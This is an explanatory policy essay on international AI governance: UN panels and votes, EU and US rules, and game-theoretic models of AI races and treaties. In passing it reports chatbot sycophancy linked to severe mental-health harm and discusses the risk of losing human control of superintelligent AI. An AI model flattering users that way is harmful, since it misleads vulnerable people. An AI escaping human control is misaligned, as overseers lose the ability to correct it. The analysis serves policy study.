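# Governing Advanced AI Without Shared Values or Agreed Rules

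## What is missing when AI has no agreed rules, and what exists instead

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. For many uses, such as sorting job applications or reading X-rays, national authorities can handle much of this governance, as they do for other products. The most capable general-purpose systems are harder to govern. They come from a few companies, most American or Chinese, and their effects cross borders. People anywhere can use a model from one country to write software, seek medical advice or plan a cyberattack. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models.

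The hardware is just as concentrated. Among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power and China roughly 15%, according to United Nations panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The two governments are rivals, neither accepts the other's authority, and within each country companies compete to build the strongest model. No court, regulator or treaty body has power over all of them. The world has no governing consensus on AI, which would require the actors who matter to agree on which rules apply and who may make them.

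### Values, beliefs and rules

The claim that the world disagrees about AI can mean three things. People may lack shared values, so that they want different things from the technology. They may lack shared beliefs about how dangerous it is. Or they may lack an authority whose right to set rules is accepted. Shared values, shared beliefs and an accepted authority can each be missing while the other two are present.

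During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union lacked shared values. They had opposed ideas of a good society, but both governments believed that a nuclear war would ruin them, and in 1972 they signed limits on their missiles. EU governments lack shared beliefs about genetically modified crops. They have a common legislature and a commitment to safe food, but they have argued for decades over whether the crops are dangerous, and since 2015 EU law has let each of them ban planting at home. Only rules are missing when several fleets fish the same stretch of open sea and every captain wants there to be fish next year and can see the stock shrinking, but no authority can set a quota.

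Better measurement can narrow a gap in beliefs, but it does little for two governments that agree on the risks and disagree on who should benefit. With AI, it is often hard to tell whether a disagreement is about the risks or about who should benefit. Before the UN's first global meeting on AI rules, in July 2026, its organisers spent six months on consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop the skills, computing and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups ranked safety first. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the governments thought AI less dangerous or simply needed the computers more.

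### Terms for cooperation without a world government

The captains face a collective action problem, in which the choice that is best for each actor leaves all of them worse off when everyone makes it. If the other fleets hold back, a captain gains by fishing more, since the stock will survive one fleet's overfishing. If they do not, a captain who holds back only leaves more fish for them. Either way, each captain does better by continuing to fish, so the stock collapses although nobody wanted that. An AI company that considers delaying a release for more safety tests may be in a similar position if a rival would take its customers in the meantime.

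States sometimes escape such traps by building a regime, which is political scientists' term for the principles, rules and decision procedures that states expect one another to follow on an issue. In the civil aviation regime, for example, governments expect each other to recognise pilots' licences and aircraft certificates that meet common minimum standards, and they revise those standards through a UN agency. When several regimes overlap on one issue and none has authority over the others, they form a regime complex. The one for climate policy includes a UN climate treaty, a separate ozone treaty that also covers some greenhouse gases, and shipping rules from another body.

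Polycentric governance is a broader idea. It means rule-making by many partly independent centres of authority that overlap and adjust to one another. The centres can be states, but also cities, standards bodies, insurers or professional associations. The adjustment is essential, so rules whose makers ignore one another would not qualify.

Consensus can mean that nearly everyone holds the same view, or it can mean a decision rule under which a text passes without a vote if nobody objects. UN members planned to adopt a declaration on pandemics by consensus in September 2026. The United States and a few others objected, and on 12 October the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, passed it by 153 to three, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The procedure failed even though opinion was nearly unanimous.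 With AI, the procedure succeeded even though governments did not all agree. The Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025, and within six months one of the governments that had let the text pass was objecting strongly.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In resolution 79/325, the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies that are the closest thing AI has to a worldwide institution. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for policy discussion and "consensus-building". Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

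The signal was weaker by February 2026, when the United States asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of panel members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 to two, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel itself, but its delegate suspected that the Russian nominee, who he said helped manage a state-owned bank, had a conflict of interest.

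The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, co-chair the panel. Its members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and review existing research in an annual report. They found that the software work AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. They also documented links between severe harm to mental health and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

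*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, reports that the panel described more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world and judged them, taken together, to be fragmented, largely voluntary and concentrated inside companies. The panel also pointed out that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

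The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy, arguing that recommendations would politicise its job of supplying evidence. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reported that they saw the document as a common baseline for all governments, including the many whose countries develop no AI. The co-chairs' caution is understandable, since Washington already accuses the UN of overreach. But if clear evidence may come too late, somebody has to act on judgement before it arrives, and the panel left that to governments.

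The governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke for the United States about AI adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Commission, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

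The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, afterwards listed four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise for development but has wide social, economic and ethical implications, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can benefit. Few governments would dispute either point, and neither commits a developer to anything.

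The Geneva meeting could not have committed anyone, and Chatham House notes that the Dialogue has no means of imposing binding limits on the United States or China. A more modest proposal, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", came out of the meeting. Its supporters want to connect existing initiatives so that different national rules can work together. Costa Rica suggested a minimum for 2027, which could include shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has so far authorised none after that.

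### The November vote on a Russian draft

Governments are paying attention to AI. At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, more than raised climate change. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told delegates that only five had raised AI four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

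Two months later, member states split over a draft resolution that Russia had brought to the Second Committee, where all member states consider economic and development questions before the full Assembly votes. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57.

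Reports differ on how many states abstained. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's own press release, gives 47, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant (Коммерсантъ), gives 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183, the number of states that voted on another of the committee's texts in the same batch.

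Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, described AI as a technology for all and said the draft's supporters want to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations. He accused Western governments of voting against the draft to put off important decisions, and of hiding that aim behind various ploys. Cuba argued that, in fairness, developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI, using it and writing its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue.

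The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the EU, said Russia's text departed from an earlier commitment and would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The British delegate said the vote showed that the text did not have consensus.

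A government's vote on one text is weak evidence of what it thinks about UN rules in general, so not all 57 votes should be counted as opposition to a UN role. In September, António Costa, the president of the European Council, had told the Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). American opposition is more fundamental. In an earlier debate on military AI, the US delegation warned against a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also opposed UN resolutions on military AI, and its own draft excludes military uses.

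The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Its resolutions on matters like this do not bind member states, so even adoption by a large majority would not change frontier developers' legal duties.

### Law in Europe, voluntary access in the United States

Binding rules on AI exist, but governments make them for their own markets. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the widest scope. It applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. "High-risk" systems, which include software for hiring or assessing loan applicants, face the most requirements. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

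In 2026, European legislators amended the Act through a package that the law firm White & Case calls the Digital Omnibus on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the package delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. For uses such as hiring and lending, the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The EU has the authority that the UN lacks, but has chosen to use part of it later than planned.

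The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has instead chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, officials use a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, but the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance.

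It is unclear what officials should do with those 30 days. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The Treasury and two security agencies take the lead, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, has only a consulting role. Yet a centre within that institute already has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Nobody outside government can yet say whether the two arrangements will be combined or run separately.

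On 29 September, Trump added another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six leading developers signed. It is also voluntary and non-binding, according to *Policy Tracker*, a bulletin from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The US government does use compulsion when its own access to AI is at stake. In a national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

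A California developer that also sells in Europe therefore has legal duties there, while the US government only asks it for voluntary access to its models. Voluntary access could still be useful, because it covers models before release and the most important companies have reason to stay on good terms with their government. But a company can withdraw when an inspection would be most awkward for it.

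### Counting the rules

Below the level of the UN and the great powers, there are many rules. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government action on the digital economy, has documented over 16,000 policy changes since 2021 in more than 50 jurisdictions. The figure covers AI as well as data protection, online content, digital taxes and other fields. The project's researchers work from official sources and check every entry in two steps. They follow each policy from first draft to adoption or removal and include guidance and enforcement alongside laws, so the total is much larger than the number of laws in force.

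Digital Policy Alert had counted over 600 regulatory and enforcement developments on AI by mid-2024. Its researchers also analyzed each requirement in eleven AI rulebooks. Over half of the requirements concerned either compliance and transparency or design and testing standards. Governments had drawn the rest from older fields such as consumer protection and data governance.

Counts of AI rules measure activity but are weak evidence of agreement, because two countries that adopt contradictory rules add two to the total. A regime complex for AI is plainly forming, but whether it is polycentric governance depends on how much the rule-makers adjust to one another, which the counts don't measure.

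### Five responses

Some people want states to negotiate one binding agreement, with a body that can check compliance and act on breaches. Others would build on the overlapping authorities that already exist, because they think many centres can experiment, correct one another and carry on if one fails. People who expect moral disagreement to last look for common rules that people can support for different reasons. Others expect rivalry to last and favour coalitions and deterrence. They may see the start of such coalitions in Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up. Some doubt that coordination will come in time and would focus on resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

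## Why uncoordinated developers and states may take more risk

Competition can lead developers who all fear a disaster to accept more risk than any of them wants. Even without competition, having many independent actors makes it more likely that one will do something harmful by mistake. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how large these effects could be and what would make them disappear.

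### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

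Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − D. The laggard therefore compares two payoffs:

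- If it holds back, the leader wins and the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
- If it cuts its safety just far enough to win, it can expect slightly less than s − D.

The laggard does at least as well by holding back when s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is more than 1.

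With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

In the race with enmity of 0.4, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.5 and the laggard 0.3. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win and both expected payoffs would double, to 1 and 0.6, but neither can achieve this alone. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could cut its own safety level to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.6. With enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's safe win, so it has no reason to agree to joint precautions unless the leader offers it a share of the gains.

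The percentages depend on the assumptions that being first is worth a great deal and that every precaution slows development, so they are not forecasts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies that enter a market late sometimes do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. The race model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think pressure from these groups explains why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from being early.

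### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
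|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The exception is when teams know only their own skill level and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

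Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability cannot tell whether it would, and in the model the safest case is when every team is this ignorant. Secrecy is at least as safe as openness when enmity is at its maximum, but openness can be safer when there is less enmity and µ is low.

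Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a more favourable result for openness. In the earlier model the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck affect the outcome of a race between two states. They use the term "decisiveness" for how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

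When rival states know each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut corners on safety if it is narrow. The first effect is larger when luck matters a lot, so public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than secrecy. In a worked example with strong enmity, secrecy becomes safer once decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner, rises above 6. More decisive races are also generally more dangerous, whether or not capabilities are public.

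One of the paper's examples, the race to build long-range missiles, shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because the result was a larger arsenal and not necessarily a more careless one. The paper's cases were also chosen to illustrate its model, so they do not test it.

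It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The UN panel's finding that AI agents' abilities double every few months might make the race seem more decisive by persuading developers that steady investment reliably brings progress. But an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that knowledge about AI leaks out and rivals copy it quickly. A small lead may therefore be worth little. The article also objects that AI competition has no finish line, whereas both models end when somebody wins.

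Both models begin by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness matter too, the risk increased in their simulations, because each state bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the protection. This version seems closer to AI development, where several companies release powerful systems and an accident at any of them could do harm.

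### When one mistaken actor is enough

Actors who want only the common good can also create too much risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases in which each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If the action would be harmful, one member who misjudges it as good is enough to cause the harm.

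Suppose five laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that all five hold back is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so there is about a 23% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to about 64%. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

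In this example, the most optimistic laboratory decides the result, even though the average laboratory judges correctly. Similarly, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The calculation assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all twenty laboratories relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistake together, the chance would stay at 5%. The risk also depends on how many actors are able to do the harmful thing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Few of them could train a leading model, so 72 greatly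 overstates how many actors face that decision. But when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, many more people can decide for themselves how to modify and use it. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world" argument concerns technologies so destructive that a few such decisions could ruin civilisation.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe several ways to do this. The simplest is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if people still disagree afterwards, or if the evidence itself is dangerous.

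An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by estimating the action's value on the assumption that everyone else who could have taken it has decided against it. In the paper's example, good and bad actions are equally likely, and the errors in actors' estimates vary as much as the actions' true values. An actor alone would act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a group of two should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only on estimates above 1.

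Their last suggestion is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, or "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might vote, follow existing law or even let its tallest member decide, since that person is no more likely to favour acting than anyone else. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until February 1975, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, California.

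National law solves only part of the problem. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the decision moves to the governments, and the most optimistic one is the most likely to allow the experiment. Relying on existing institutions therefore has limits, and this applies to AI too.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite bias. If twenty governments must all approve a treaty that would benefit everyone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%. Majority voting avoids both biases if members judge reasonably well and accept the result.

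Bostrom and his colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that if everyone deferred to the group, there would be fewer whistleblowers and perhaps fewer scientific rebels. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. An online essay makes the stronger claim in its title, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. In answer to their own objection, Bostrom and his colleagues say that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also think that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. This is plausible but hard to check. The case for deference is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, and Ellsberg's leak is a poor guide to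 such actions.

### Whether assurance is enough

Even when developers know they would all be better off with more caution, the right remedy depends on what each would gain by rushing alone. Suppose two developers can each test their model thoroughly or rush. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them.

| One developer's choice | Payoff if the other tests | Payoff if the other rushes |
|---|---|---|
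| Test thoroughly | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |
| Rush and pay a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the two developers face the same problem as the fishing captains. Game theorists call the two-player version a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by rushing, whether the other rushes (2 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3). So both rush and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if neither rushed.

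With the penalty, the developers are in a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each developer now prefers to test if it is sure the other will, because testing then gives it a payoff of 3 and rushing gives it 2.5. If it expects the other to rush, it prefers to rush too. With these payoffs, a developer should test if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to test.

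A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt call for different policies. In a stag hunt, credible evidence that the others are testing can be enough to persuade a developer to test too, so inspections, published safety plans and visits to each other's laboratories may solve the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knows its rival is testing still gains by rushing, so inspection helps only if somebody then rewards testing or penalises rushing. Askell and colleagues note that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. A policymaker who cannot tell which situation developers face therefore has some reason to change the payoffs as well as provide assurance.

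The paper identifies five ways to make cooperation more likely. A policy can raise the 3 in the table that each developer gets when both test, raise the 0 that a developer gets when it tests alone, lower the 4 or the 2 that developers get by rushing, or make each developer more confident that the other will test. The paper's practical suggestions include joint safety research, more openness to outside scrutiny, and legal or financial incentives to meet high standards. Joint work between competitors has to stay within antitrust law.

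Repeated competition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, because a developer that rushes now may lose its rivals' cooperation later. But Askell and her colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. A developer that expects one breakthrough to decide the competition has little reason to worry about retaliation.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the race to AGI. Many supporters of racing think the winner would gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, which would make rushing while others hold back very attractive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent that view as a prisoner's dilemma and dispute it, arguing that the prize may be smaller than supporters think and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

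In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race to build it would make great-power war and loss of human control more likely and endanger liberal democracy. States that care most about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint to winning. This makes the situation a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt.

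*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Because the catastrophe would harm everyone equally, whoever caused it, only the advantage of being first affects a player's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so. The argument fails if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, for example because the rival then slows down as well.

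Much of this disagreement is about facts. If whoever wins by rushing would probably lose control of their system, rushing alone gains little and the race is closer to a stag hunt. If the winner would probably keep control, or if their rival will deploy anyway, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely. Better evidence about how controllable advanced AI is could therefore change which policies would work, even if nobody's values changed.

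### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a stag hunt, a change in beliefs can start a race even if the payoffs stay the same. In the example with the penalty, a developer that puts the chance of its rival testing at 60% should test. If a speech or a news report lowers its estimate to 40%, it should rush, and its rival may then rush too. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that needlessly adversarial talk about AI could become self-fulfilling in this way.

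Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two sides that are trying to win, and Chinese leaders do not describe AI in those terms. On this view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American, which use the fear of China to resist regulation.

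Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke (2025), in The Wire China, give some evidence for this. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that the government mainly wants companies to adopt AI for economic growth. They found no sign of a large state project to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) adds that China's main plan for AI adoption, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore" paths for developing it. The Transformer article draws on work its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support.

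Transformer also reports an example of how race talk might do harm. In summer 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. The remark illustrates how race talk could affect Chinese policy, but it does not show that the policy changed.

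Evidence suggests that the AI rivalry between the United States and China does not depend on American rhetoric. In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an order that Xi Jinping gave in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. Official plans are also limited evidence of what a state might do in secret. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that did not appear on most maps.

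These facts show that China competes in AI, but not that it is racing to build AGI before the United States at any cost. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society accepts that the competition and its risks are real but considers the story of a decisive race for AGI incomplete. His view seems the best reading of the public evidence, though Chinese plans could change, particularly if leaders in Beijing believed that Washington was about to gain a permanent advantage.

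The objection is strongest if the two governments are in a stag hunt, because hostile talk can then destroy the trust that would have kept both of them careful. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, friendlier language alone would not make them careful. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, competition among American companies could still produce the corner-cutting that Armstrong and his colleagues describe. Those companies are all subject to the US government, which could change their payoffs by law without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

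## The case for one binding international agreement

American law could slow a race among American companies, but it would not bind developers elsewhere. Supporters of a binding international agreement think some technologies are too dangerous to be limited in only some countries. They want states to accept common limits, let inspectors check compliance, and act together against anyone who breaks them.

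### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the papers on the race model and the unilateralist's curse, gave the most general argument for such powers. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

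Nuclear weapons turned out to be a grey ball, a technology that is harmful but does not by default destroy civilization, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, since other physicists would have found it, and they could not have confiscated every window and battery. Many cities would eventually have been destroyed.

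How much damage such an invention does depends on how well society can control what people and states do. Bostrom calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition", and it has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every serious crime before it happens.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when national security is at stake.
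- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

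The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning people who cause harm by mistake. People in the apocalyptic residual intend the harm, so sharing evidence with them would not help and the threat of punishment may not deter them. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Civilisation would not survive if each of them could destroy a city, or if even one of them released a sufficiently deadly virus.

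Reducing the number of remaining potential attackers would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number required is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Cutting the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 then lowers the risk by only about 8%.

People with ordinary motives can also cause a disaster. A new weapon might give the advantage to whichever state strikes first, or billions of people might each do a little damage, as they do by emitting greenhouse gases. Bostrom's AI example is a race like the one he modelled with Armstrong and Shulman, in which a developer can lose its lead by being cautious.

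He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Halting all technological development is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, although slowing the most dangerous research could buy time. Changing people's motives would make the world safe only if it worked on almost everyone. He therefore turns to policing that can stop individuals before they act, and to global governance that can make states cooperate. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its laboratories would endanger all the others.

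This reasoning shows what a treaty might be for, but not that AI is a black ball. It also doesn't single out a treaty as the answer, since Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone else would, in theory, do just as well. People who prefer a treaty need a further reason, such as the value of states' consent.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

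The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draft a strict agreement with 15 articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

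The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved methods and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
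| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |

The upper limit is a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so companies had already passed it when the draft appeared. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not retrain them on a large scale.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The authors calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with one small cluster would make slow progress.

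The draft also bans some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this ban is unwelcome but necessary, citing evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models.

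A technical body would coordinate the checking, under an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. The Council acts only when both agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council can order an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours, but either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence efforts and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

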